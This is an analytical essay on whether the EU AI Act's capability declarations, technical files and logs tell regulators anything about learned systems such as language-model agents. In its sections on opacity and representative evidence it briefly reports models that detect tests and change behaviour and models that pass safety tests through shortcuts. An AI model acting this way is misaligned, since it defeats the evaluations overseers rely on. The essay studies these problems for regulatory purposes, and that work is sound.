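# Capability declarations, functional mapping and traceability: when do they stop working for learned AI systems?

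## How learned systems are made and what civilian rules ask of them

Governments that regulate civilian artificial intelligence rely heavily on documents. Under the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, a company that sells an AI system for a sensitive use such as hiring will have to state what the system is for and what it can do, describe how it works, and build it to keep logs. Inspectors can use these records to judge whether the system may stay on the market. The method comes from regulating ordinary products. There is disagreement about whether it works for AI systems whose behaviour comes from training, and the disagreement is partly about how developers make such systems.

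### Written programs and trained models

In a conventional program, a person writes the rules. A bank's programmer might write a line that refuses every applicant with a credit score under 600. Anyone who reads the code can find that line, ask the programmer why the number is 600, and change it. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) explains that in machine learning, people write a learning algorithm, which processes training data to produce the rules. A *learned system* is one whose behaviour comes from numbers, called *parameters*, that are fitted to data in this way.

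Their example is small enough to follow by hand. A bank holds records of past loans, with each borrower's age, gender and credit score and a note of whether the borrower repaid. Its analysts assume that the chance of repayment is a weighted sum:

chance of repayment = b₀ + b₁ × age + b₂ × gender + b₃ × credit score

Training means finding the four values b₀ to b₃ that make the formula's errors on the past loans as small as possible. This usually means minimising the sum of the squared differences between the formula's prediction and what happened, counting 1 for a repaid loan and 0 for a default. The quantity that training minimises or maximises is the *training objective*. The bank's analysts picked the records, the variables and the objective, but not the weights, which were calculated from those choices. The result is still easy to read. If b₂ is not zero, an auditor can see at once that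 the model scores men and women differently, and the bank can override it (though credit score may carry some of the same information).

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are made by the same basic procedure, but they have billions or even trillions of parameters, too many to read in this way. They are first trained to predict text. At each position in a passage, the model outputs a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the one that followed. Developers then usually train the model further on examples of good answers and with a numerical reward for answers that people prefer. No parameter in the finished model corresponds to a rule like the one about 600. Hadfield and Clark consider such models difficult to interpret and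 very difficult to modify on purpose.

The training objective also differs from the *declared function*, meaning what the seller says the system is for and does. A company can sell a text predictor as a tool for ranking job applicants, but nobody wrote rules for the ranking, so that ability has to emerge from prediction and later training. Hadfield and Clark expect the gap between what designers intend and what systems do to grow, for two reasons. People want these systems for problems that people cannot solve themselves, which makes wrong answers hard to recognise. Customers also use one general model for tasks its designers never tested.

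Customers rarely use the bare model. The developer of a CV-screening product, for example, may license a language model from another company and add a prompt, here a standing text instruction to rank applicants against a job advertisement. The developer may also add tools, such as a connection to the employer's database, and a memory that stores recruiters' earlier corrections. Changing the prompt, tools or memory can change the ranking even when the model's parameters stay the same. With enough tools and freedom, the product becomes an *AI agent*, a system that pursues a goal over many steps and chooses how to reach it.

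A learned system's conduct can also change with its surroundings. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a 2025 trial in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. The first version lost money, partly by selling metal cubes below cost. A later version, with better models and a second agent acting as chief executive, did much better in Anthropic's own offices. At the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. One anecdote cannot establish how often this happens, but in this case the system's conduct changed while its declared function stayed the same.

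### Who answers for a system

The AI Act assigns duties by role. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines the *provider* as whoever develops or commissions an AI system or model and puts it on the market under their own name, and the *deployer* as whoever uses the system professionally. In the Commission's example of the CV-screening tool, the developer is the provider and a bank that uses the tool is the deployer. If the developer licensed its language model from another provider, that provider has its own duties.

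An outside auditor is called a *notified body*, a testing and certification firm that a national authority has designated for the work. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, lists technology codes that these firms must use to specify what they are competent to assess. The codes separate symbolic and expert systems from machine learning, and put generative and general-purpose AI in a separate class. Agents fall under a catch-all code for "other emerging AI technologies".

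Many systems will never undergo an outside audit. Most of the Act's heavy duties concern two groups of *high-risk* systems. The first is products, or safety components of products, that already fall under certain EU product laws, such as those on medical devices. The second is systems used in the eight areas listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring. Within the Annex III group, notified bodies, which act as outside auditors, are currently involved only with biometric systems. The provider of a CV-screening tool checks its own compliance, which the Act calls a *conformity assessment*, so the quality of its documents matters more.

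The regulator is normally a national market surveillance authority. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models and, with exceptions, systems that a provider builds on a model from its own corporate group. For those systems, the Office has the power to inspect premises, order access to a system and explanations of it, and fine companies that supply incorrect or misleading information.

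### Three instruments

A *capability declaration* is a provider's statement of what a system can and cannot do. Under the Act, it starts from the *intended purpose*, the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, marketing and technical file. The Act defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve that purpose. The accuracy figures in the file therefore measure how well the CV tool ranks applicants and need not cover what else the underlying model can do. Providers must also list foreseeable unintended outcomes, but again "in view of the intended purpose".

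Engineers in older safety fields go further and keep a *functional mapping*, which documents links in both directions between each required function and the part of the system that carries it out. The Act's nearest equivalent is the technical documentation that the European Commission's *Annex IV* page sets out. Providers must describe the general logic of the system and its algorithms, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the system optimises for, and "the relevance of the different parameters". They must also explain how the software components feed into each other and describe the training data and tests. This falls short of a full mapping because the list does not require providers to link every function to a component.

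A provider could account for the loan model's parameters in four lines. The maker of a CV tool built on a language model can describe the prompt, the database connection and the training choices, but the language model will probably appear in the architecture diagram as a single box.

The remaining instrument, *ex post traceability*, is the ability to use records to reconstruct what a system did and why after an event. Article 12, as given on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, requires high-risk systems to allow automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications (changes large enough to call for a new assessment) and support monitoring by the provider and the deployer. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance: the start and end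 of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified it. For other high-risk systems, the standard is a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose", so the provider's own declaration influences how much its system must record.

### General-purpose models and the American frontier laws

A *general-purpose model* can do many tasks, and companies can build it into many products, so a scheme that starts from a single use fits it badly. Lawmakers added separate duties for providers of such models late in the negotiations. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, these providers must keep technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the authorities on request. They must also give companies that build on the model enough information for "a good understanding of the capabilities and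 limitations", have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risk from the most capable models.

Even here, the required file still starts with purpose. It begins with the tasks that the model is intended to perform, according to the copy of the official text in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 11 Technical Documentation Referred to in Article 53(1), Point (a)*. This list can only be partial, because the law defines such a model as one that performs a wide range of distinct tasks.

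American state laws on frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose ones, only partly overlap with this. California's Senate Bill 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its duties concern "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents". *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that neither term has a direct counterpart in the EU regime. The operation count is a proxy for capability that a regulator can apply without knowing what the model does.

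The Paypers, a trade news site, reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) that since January 2026 California's law has required developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 15 days. New York will require such frameworks, and reports within 72 hours, from 1 January 2027, when a similar Illinois law also takes effect. The law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) that Illinois will add annual independent audits from 2028. These duties mainly concern how a developer manages risk rather than a technical file for each product, so the European Act is the fullest test of the three instruments. Schwab and colleagues found that, among twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer, only the EU places a binding duty to evaluate on model developers.

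### The inheritance from product safety

The Act's drafters took its structure from existing law, tying the high-risk rules to the New Legislative Framework, the EU's common regime for putting products on the market (*Recital 9*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) describes how that regime works. The law states the result that a product must achieve. At the Commission's request, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write technical standards that specify how to demonstrate that result. Once the EU's Official Journal cites a standard, a provider that follows it has a *presumption of conformity*, meaning that authorities presume it meets the matching legal requirement. A conformity assessment then verifies the evidence, through the provider's own controls or with an outside body.

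This suits machines that people designed part by part. Hadfield and Clark give the example of a combustion engine, in which a spark ignites compressed fuel, the pressure moves a piston, and the piston moves gears and then wheels. The maker can say what the engine is for, a drawing can show what each part contributes, and after a breakdown a mechanic can look for the part that failed. A buyer who tests one engine also learns a good deal about the next one off the production line.

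Bisconti and Galisai point out that standards presuppose stable methods which independent parties can apply with consistent results, but a learned model can give different outputs to the same input. They still think standards can work if laboratories check whether measured properties stay within stated limits and do not expect identical outputs. The European Union also acknowledges the difficulty in the Omnibus, where it names "unpredictable model behaviour" among the risks that the high-risk requirements address.

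### What applies in December 2026

The Act takes effect in stages. The dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and from the Omnibus, which postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, including intended purpose; first prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models |
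| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, apart from the postponed ones |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in products under EU product law |

As of 6 December 2026, the duties on general-purpose models apply, but the requirements for the Annex IV file and the Article 12 logs do not yet. The European Union justified the delay by pointing to the late arrival of standards and national authorities. Most high-risk systems already on sale when the rules start will stay outside them until their design changes significantly. No provider has yet had to defend an Annex IV file before a regulator, so evidence on whether such files work must come from older fields of engineering and from experiments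 on models. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, according to a passage that Verfassungsblog quotes.

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act tacitly assumes systems with clear boundaries at deployment, risks that stay fairly stable, and human actors with distinct roles. They find these assumptions workable for many conventional AI systems but brittle for agents. A CV-screening tool could be a conventional system, such as a formula with four weights, or an agent that searches the web for applicants and writes to them. Its provider could file the same kinds of document in both cases, which leaves open what must be true of a system before a regulator can learn anything about its behaviour from those documents.

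## What a control object is, and the argument that it can lose its meaning

A *control object* is the thing that a rule acts on and an inspector checks. For a CV-screening tool, it might be the provider's statement of purpose, a design document, a test report or a log. Inspectors rely on these because they cannot watch every recruiter use the tool. A control object's value depends on what it reveals about something the inspector does not see, such as how the tool will treat the next thousand applicants.

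Simple arithmetic shows how much a check can reveal. Suppose that half the CV tools on the market are acceptable, and that every acceptable tool passes the check. If one in five unacceptable tools also passes, a pass raises the odds that a tool is acceptable from 1:1 to 5:1, or from 50% to about 83%. If all the unacceptable tools pass too, the odds stay at 1:1 and the inspector has learned nothing. In general:

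odds after a pass = odds before × (share of acceptable tools that pass ÷ share of unacceptable tools that pass)

A control object loses its meaning as the ratio in brackets falls towards one, which can happen even when every provider fully complies. Nobody has such figures for technical files under the AI Act, whose high-risk rules do not yet apply, so the debate is about what would raise or lower the ratio.

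Car safety testing shows what a high ratio depends on. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) points out that American regulators crash cars mainly at 35 miles per hour (56 km/h) and draw conclusions about speeds they never test. They can do this because of Newton's second law, F = m × a. A slower crash means less deceleration and therefore less force, so a car that protects its passengers at 56 km/h should also protect them at 40 km/h.

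### Four conditions

For a learned system, four things have to hold, at least roughly, before checks on documents, tests and logs tell a regulator much about behaviour:

1. The declared function constrains behaviour, so that someone who knows what the system is for can rule out most of what it might otherwise do.
2. The evidence represents the conditions of use, or a theory links the tested cases to the untested ones.
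3. The system in use is the one that the assessor examined, or differs only in ways that leave the findings true.
4. The records are enough to reconstruct an event and its cause.

Stanovsky and colleagues use an imaginary talking toy to illustrate the problem with representative evidence. A regulator writes six questions to test whether the toy refuses dangerous requests. The three dangerous ones contain the word "help" ("Can you help me build a bomb?") and the three harmless ones do not. A model that has learned to refuse any request containing "help" passes all six, but then answers a child who asks it to "provide instructions for building a bomb". Real models have taken similar shortcuts. One group tended to answer yes to any question containing the phrase "Do you see a", whatever the picture showed.

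A particular worry with AI agents is that the system may change. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts untraceably during use cannot currently meet the AI Act's essential requirements.

*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) grades records by what an auditor could later do with them. The paper puts today's Annex IV file and Article 12 logs at the bottom level, which is sufficient for monitoring a system as a whole. At the next level, an auditor can put the steps behind one decision in order. To find out which component caused the decision, someone must also be able to re-run a step with a different action while holding everything else constant, including the random choices.

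The three instruments depend on these conditions to different degrees. A capability declaration depends mostly on the declared function and the tests behind it. A functional mapping goes out of date if the system changes. A log can be useful even when nobody could have predicted the event it records.

### The argument and the objections to it

No single author sets out the case against the three instruments in full. Assembled from legal scholarship, certification engineering and AI evaluation, it has two premises and a conclusion:

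1. Capability declarations, functional mappings and records inform a regulator about safety only where the four conditions roughly hold.
2. Some learned systems fail one or more of the conditions.
3. For those systems, compliance does not support the claim that the system is safe.

Stanovsky and colleagues come closest to this position. They argue that a regulator can learn from a test only if a causal theory connects it to future performance, and that no such theory exists for deep learning, the training of many-layered networks such as language models. In their view, even full disclosure of the training data and the network's design, which they associate with the AI Act, would not solve this problem. They ask for the best theory that science has at the time, not a perfect one.

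A critic could object that the instruments don't need all four conditions, since regulators have long approved medicines on trial results without fully knowing how the medicines work. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) makes a similar argument about AI, accepting that no finite set of tests can guarantee how a neural network will behave in every real situation and proposing a statistical certificate issued before deployment. If such certificates work, measured failure rates could partly serve the purpose that a link between function and behaviour serves for a machine.

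Another reply to the claim that some learned systems fail the conditions is that providers can often fix the failure by freezing an agent's memory, removing tools or keeping fuller logs. Nannini and colleagues tell providers to begin with an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. This inventory can be short even when the model's choices are unpredictable. For example, an agent with no connection to an email account cannot email rejection letters, whatever its parameters contain.

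One objection to this conclusion is that compliance has other uses. An authority can punish a false statement in a file, and a developer may find a fault while writing the file. The public also relies on licensed doctors without a diagram of how they think. These are good reasons to keep the paperwork, but they concern the provider's incentives and diligence and don't show whether this particular system is safe.

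*Governing Hyperobjects*, an essay in the *Network Law Review*, makes a much broader version of the argument. It classes AI with global warming as too large and entangled for conventional regulation to contain. But it accepts that any particular AI system is easy to isolate and regulate as an ordinary object. A technical file describes a particular system, so the essay's thesis, even if true, would not show that the file is meaningless.

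### Four ways to lose meaning

Sometimes a control object describes nothing definite. If a provider writes that its tool "supports recruiters in finding talent", no ranking of applicants could contradict the claim. Khutsishvili (2025) makes a related criticism of the law's own vocabulary in *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act*. She argues that legislators invented the category "general-purpose AI" and fixed its meaning while the science was still changing, which gives regulators false confidence that they can classify and understand these systems. That criticism of the category is fair, but a provider can still make a precise claim about one model.

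In other cases the requirement is definite enough, but any system would pass. For example, American forensic laboratories must validate probabilistic genotyping software, which estimates how strongly a DNA sample points to a suspect, before using it in casework. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) compared five validation reports with ASB 018, a 2020 standard meant to make laboratories work out which samples the software handles reliably and restrict its use to those. All five reports could pass as compliant, but none set such limits.

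Two of the laboratories gave the software the true number of people in each test sample, which analysts in real cases have to estimate. In a New York report that used analysts' estimates, the analysts underestimated the number for 25 of 40 five-person samples. The standard allows such gaps because its requirements use verbs such as "address" and "consider", and a laboratory can meet those requirements with little or no testing.

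Jin and colleagues deliberately read the standard as permissively as its wording allows. Of the five reports, all on the same product, STRmix, only one claimed to comply with the standard, and three were older than it. The study therefore shows what the wording permits but does not measure how often laboratories exploit it. It also describes the opposite case, in which the limits were definite enough for a sample to fail them. In *U.S. v. Ortiz* and *U.S. v. Johnston*, federal courts excluded the software's results because the samples fell outside the range that the laboratory had validated.

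A claim can also be definite, and even true, when nobody outside the company can check it. American courts use COMPAS, a statistical model, to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. A trained reviewer could assess the model, but according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), trade secrecy prevents the review. The Wisconsin Supreme Court could not verify the method but let judges keep using COMPAS, with written warnings about its limits.

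Finally, a claim that was once true may no longer be. A CV tool might pass an honest and demanding test in January and then store six months of recruiters' corrections in its memory. The January report was accurate, but by July the tool has changed. A better-designed test would not have prevented this, so the provider needs a rule for when to test again.

### Three test cases

All four conditions hold for a hand-written lift controller with the rule that the doors open only when the car has stopped at a floor. In a ten-storey building, the car can be at any of ten floors, going up, going down or standing still, with its doors open or closed, and each of ten buttons can be lit or unlit. That makes 10 × 3 × 2 × 2¹⁰ = 61,440 combinations, and a computer can check the rule in all of them. An inspector can also compare the installed code with the approved code and replay a fault from the sensor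 log.

The AI Act's definition of an AI system may not distinguish this controller from a chatbot. It describes a system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", and Clarke (2026), in *An Evaluation of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, argues that any software does this, including a program that valued bakery goods in 1951. The legislators wrote in the preamble that they did not mean to cover rules that people alone define. Clarke, who is not a lawyer, thinks the definition covers them anyway.

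A credit score from *logistic regression* is a learned system. It takes the weighted sum from the earlier loan example, z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …, and converts it into a probability between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The odds of repayment, p / (1 − p), then equal eᶻ. If training gives the applicant's credit score a weight of 0.01, an extra 100 points multiply the odds by e¹, or about 2.7, when the other inputs stay the same. This holds for every applicant, including those nobody has tested. A bank that keeps the inputs and the version of the weights can recompute any past decision.

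The credit formula's weak point is its reliance on representative evidence. Weights fitted to data from years of growth may be poor predictors of who repays in a recession. An auditor would then know exactly how the formula scores applicants, but not whether its predictions are still right.

With a language-model agent, the problem starts earlier. Nannini and colleagues describe recruitment agents that screen CVs, rank candidates, arrange interviews, draft rejection emails and hold a first interview by chat. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) says that in such products the user sets the goal and the AI determines the means. An agent told to fill a vacancy by Friday might rank the CVs it has, search the web for more candidates or drop anyone who replies slowly. The description "recruitment assistant" covers all of these actions. The websites and applicants the agent encounters after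 testing may differ from those in the test, its memory may change how it ranks people, and a log of its steps may not show which one led to a rejection.

The credit formula and the agent both come from training, so being learned cannot be the criterion. An inspector may also be unable to understand hand-written code, such as a program of several million lines whose programmers have all left the company. It is more useful to ask whether someone can work out a system's behavior from its documents.

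### Three meanings of "cannot be recovered"

Discussions of unpredictable AI mix several claims of very different strength. An inspector cannot work out the credit score's behaviour from its declared function but can work it out from the weights, as with gender in the loan example. The inspector therefore has good reason to demand the weights.

Anyone who has a language model's parameters can run it and see how it responds to a given input, but can't read a general statement about all inputs directly from the parameters. Stanovsky and colleagues give the example of proving that a model will begin every sentence with a capital letter, whatever a user types. They class this problem as NP-complete, which means no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

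To say that nobody can recover the behaviour at all would be a far stronger claim. It would be true only if an observer could learn nothing about the next run from even thousands of runs under realistic conditions, and hardly any useful product is like that. Stanovsky and colleagues come close to this claim when they write that no benchmark, of any size, can currently be known to indicate future behaviour. Their toy example supports a weaker claim, because one extra question that left out the word "help" would have exposed that particular shortcut, although others might have remained.

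### Kinds of opacity

What a regulator should demand depends on why the system is hard to see into. Jenna Burrell's typology of 2016, as Rost summarises it, separates deliberate secrecy by companies or states, technical illiteracy (most people cannot read code) and the opacity of machine-learning algorithms operating at scale. Rost extends the typology from algorithms to the institutions that oversee them and distinguishes six kinds:

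| Kind of opacity | What stands in the overseer's way | Does disclosure cure it, according to Rost? |
|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | The owner keeps the system secret | Yes |
| Complexity | Reviewers have more material than they can examine | Partly |
| Regulatory | Standards bodies turn values such as fairness into technical specifications | Partly |
| Epistemic | AI capabilities have no equivalent of counting centrifuges in a nuclear inspection | No |
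| Adversarial | The system detects a test and changes its behaviour | No |
| Self-referential | The company sets, runs and interprets its own checks | No |

Proprietary opacity is Burrell's deliberate secrecy, while complexity and epistemic opacity develop her third kind and include technical illiteracy. The other kinds are new. The AI Act's technical file remedies secrecy, at least towards the authorities that may read it, so it would suit COMPAS well. But if a model behaves differently under test, an accurate file could report excellent results that do not carry over to ordinary use.

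The evidence behind the scheme is thin. Rost alone rated six oversight arrangements, from American sentencing tools to the voluntary commitments of AI companies, and the evidence for each kind of opacity comes mainly from one of them. The nuclear case does not involve AI. Oversight looked weakest for the most capable systems, but the institutions overseeing them are also the youngest, and Rost says the sample cannot separate the two explanations. The scheme is also not quite consistent, because Rost places the point where disclosure stops working below epistemic opacity, yet answers "no" for that kind as well. Rost offers the pattern as a hypothesis for other raters to test, and it is most useful as a checklist.

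### Audits as rituals

A more general doubt about paperwork is older than the AI Act. In *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification*, Power (1999) argued that political demands for accountability had led organisations to formalise their performance so that auditors could check it. He also argued that people expected more of these audits than they could deliver, and that the checking could harm the organisation. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) quotes an earlier remark of Power's that an audit is "an active process of making things auditable".

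For a CV tool, the danger would be that an inspector can tick off a trail of policies, sign-offs and meeting minutes while nobody examines the rankings. Power (2024), in *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, answers critics of the thesis with a model in which the audit trail shapes the people who produce it. Roughly, they get into the habit of producing more auditable records.

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat supports part of this thesis and also provides a reply to it. Factories there hired the auditors who measured their pollution and often paid them less than the measurements cost. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) compared the auditors' readings with independent ones. They found that 29% of reports under the ordinary system falsely showed pollution below the legal limit, with many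 of the false readings just under it.

Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment covering 473 factories. They assigned auditors to a random half of the factories, paid these auditors a fixed fee from a central pool and told them there was a 20% chance of an unannounced second measurement. In the second year, they also tied the auditors' pay to accuracy. Auditors became 80% less likely to falsely report compliance, and those who worked in both groups were more truthful in the reformed one. Factories in that group then cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The researchers introduced the measures together, so their separate effects are unknown.

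The Gujarat audits had become close to a ritual, and better incentives restored much of their value within two years. But the reform relied on a technical agency that could return to the same place, usually within a couple of weeks, and measure the same pollutant. Many providers of high-risk AI systems assess their own systems, so there is no outside auditor whose incentives a regulator could change. A second person must also be able to measure what the file claims. An inspector could repeat a test of how often a CV tool rejects women who meet the stated criteria, but to check that it "ranks candidates fairly", the inspector would first have to decide what to measure.

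## What a declared purpose or capability tells a regulator

Suppose the maker of a CV-screening tool makes three statements about it: it is for ranking applicants by how well they fit a job, it can estimate an applicant's age from their graduation year, and it usually ranks the older of two equally qualified applicants lower. A regulator who confirms the purpose still doesn't know whether the tool can estimate age. Even after confirming that it can, the regulator doesn't know whether it ranks older applicants lower, because a model can estimate age without using it in the ranking.

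Each statement also needs a different kind of proof. The provider chooses the purpose, so its instructions and marketing are enough to establish it. An ability takes one clear demonstration. A tendency is a rate, which means little without the conditions behind it, such as the jobs, applicants and prompt. Sales language makes the three hard to tell apart. "Our tool finds the best candidates" could describe any of them, and a regulator would learn how the tool treats people only if it described a tendency. The AI Act starts with the purpose.

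### How purpose decides the risk class

If a company sells a language model as a tool for ranking applicants, the system is high-risk, because hiring is one of the uses in Annex III. If the company sells the same model, with the same parameters, for correcting the spelling in job advertisements, it probably isn't. A regulator can therefore learn from the risk class what the provider plans for the system, but very little about the model inside it.

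Providers classify their own systems, under the supervision of the national authorities. The European Commission, in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), asks them to describe the intended use and the system's functions unambiguously. According to Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026), the draft takes into account how much a hiring tool actually influences employment decisions, so the tool may still be high-risk even if a person formally makes the final choice.

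General-purpose systems are harder to classify, because a chatbot can rank CVs whether or not anyone sells it for that. Under the draft, classification depends on how the provider presents the system. If the provider's materials describe it as broadly applicable and don't consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses count as part of the intended purpose and the system is high-risk, especially where its capabilities make such uses feasible and foreseeable. To exclude high-risk uses, a provider must do so clearly and concretely in all its materials. Forbidding hiring decisions in the terms of service isn't enough if the provider's website shows a recruiter sorting CVs with the product.

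If a provider properly excludes such a use and a bank still uses the chatbot to rank applicants, the bank may take on a provider's duties because it has changed the intended purpose. The exclusion can move responsibility from one company to another, but it doesn't change how well the chatbot ranks applicants.

The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads the draft guidelines as creating a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk, and thinks this may set a high bar. Many providers advertise their general-purpose products for recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions. The guidelines are not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Legal 500 still described them as a draft on 12 November 2026.

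The draft would make a misleading statement of purpose harder to maintain, because authorities could use the provider's own marketing as evidence against it. Legislators went further with the new ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that a provider breaks the ban if making such images is the system's intended purpose, or if the system's design makes them a foreseeable and reproducible result and there are no adequate safeguards. A general image generator capable of making such images may stay on sale if its filters reliably stop them, so the provider needs evidence of how the system behaves, whatever the product is for.

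### The case against regulating the general-purpose model

A declared purpose is most informative when the developer trained the system for that purpose. To test a credit-scoring model, an evaluator can keep some past loans out of the training data and compare the model's predictions with whether the borrowers repaid. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a test has an obvious target and a limited scope, and that other evaluators can repeat it. Developers train a general-purpose model to predict text, which gives an evaluator no comparable target. Evaluators instead test broad abilities such as reasoning, often with multiple-choice questions, and the results may be only weakly related to how the model performs in a real job.

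Wang and colleagues conclude that general-purpose models make poor regulatory targets. The same model can screen tenants, write children's stories and draft legal documents. These uses carry dangers that have little in common, including discrimination, unsuitable content and invented facts. A rule for the whole model can't account for the details that make each use dangerous, so regulators have to base it on technical properties such as size and training compute. Wang and colleagues call such rules "broad in scope, but shallow in substance" and would rather regulate uses and their effects.

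A New Mexico bill, for example, would require disclosure of the "factors in the data" behind an AI system's output. A bank could list those factors for its loan formula, but nobody could do so for a large language model.

Rules about uses also have a gap, because some dangers don't belong to any use a company would declare. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter warning EU leaders that the latest models have acquired dangerous cyberattack abilities and that AI systems have attacked European computer networks. No provider would list cyberattacks as an intended purpose, and rules for hiring or lending tools would not cover them. This is a good reason to keep some duties on the model itself, even if those duties are crude.

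A defender of declarations could also argue that they matter as commitments, even when they predict little. A car warranty doesn't explain how the engine works, but the maker has to pay if the engine fails, so a maker who expects failures will hesitate to offer a long one. A wrong statement can be expensive under the AI Act too. Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* notes that authorities can penalise a provider that misclassifies a high-risk system.

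How far a regulator can rely on a commitment depends on the chance that someone will discover a lie. If a false claim would earn a provider €1 million and lead to a €10 million fine on discovery, lying is profitable on average if the chance of discovery is below 10%. That chance may be high for a claim such as "we do not market this tool for hiring", which anyone can compare with the company's website. It is lower for a claim about how the tool treats older applicants, because checking it takes access and careful testing. The provider itself may not know whether such a claim is true. The threat of a fine gives it a reason to find out, but also a reason to make the claim too vague to be false.

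### Why a measured capability is a lower bound

One success proves that a model has an ability, but failures don't prove that the ability is missing. When testers report that a model solves 40% of a set of programming problems, they have measured it with a particular prompt, particular tools and a limit on time and money. Someone else may get more out of the same model:

performance in the test ≤ best performance with any prompt, tools and effort

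The number of attempts alone can make a large difference to a model's success rate. If a model solves a problem in 5% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving the problem at least once in k attempts is 1 − 0.95ᵏ. A tester who allows one attempt per problem would report a 5% success rate, while a user who makes 50 attempts and can recognise a correct answer would have about a 92% chance of getting one.

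Testers may also have less access than later users. The forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, about an Anthropic model from 2024, inferred that the British government's AI Safety Institute had only shallow access when it tested the model. Such a tester might miss a dangerous ability that users would find later, with more time and better techniques. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had let outside testers turn down or switch off a model's safety filters. The claim about the institute's access was a guess, but the same concern would apply to any test in which the model refuses to answer, because a model that refuses may still be able to help.

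The inequality holds only for the task as the testers score it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents do substantially worse when graders judge the work as a whole than when an algorithm scores it. A program can pass every automatic test and still be too messy to use. So a score may understate what a model could do with more help and overstate how much of its work an employer would accept.

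The half-the-time standard also matters because a hospital or an employer would want to know which tasks a model completes 99% of the time. METR says that measuring this accurately would take many more tasks, including very short ones.

Estimates also depend on which tasks the testers choose. After METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 rose by 55%, while its estimates for two versions of the older GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although the models had not changed (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). A provider that had honestly declared the earlier GPT-5 figure in a technical file would have been off by a large margin within months.

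This kind of measurement is getting harder. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. At that pace the figure would reach about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, in a year. Testers would then need tasks of that length, and skilled people to spend weeks on each one for comparison. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) reports that most AI benchmarks saturate within years or even months, meaning that the best models score so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates them. A near-perfect score on such a test shows that a model is at least this good, but not how much better it might be.

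It is fairly easy to support a declaration that a model *can* do something under stated conditions. For dangerous abilities, though, regulators mostly want to hear that a model *cannot* do something. A failed attempt is weak evidence of that unless the testers tried about as hard as a determined user would.

### Training compute as a substitute

Capability is hard to measure, so legislators have also used the number of arithmetic operations that went into training, which is easier to count. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore systemic risk. The provider can contest this, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold as having systemic risk. California's threshold is 10²⁶.

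Engineers usually estimate the operations for a model's initial training on text, called *pre-training*, as 6 × the number of parameters × the number of word fragments in the data. For a model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion fragments, this gives

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵

which is above the European line and below the Californian one. Both laws also count later work on the model. The AI Act's preamble mentions fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, and the Californian law includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications.

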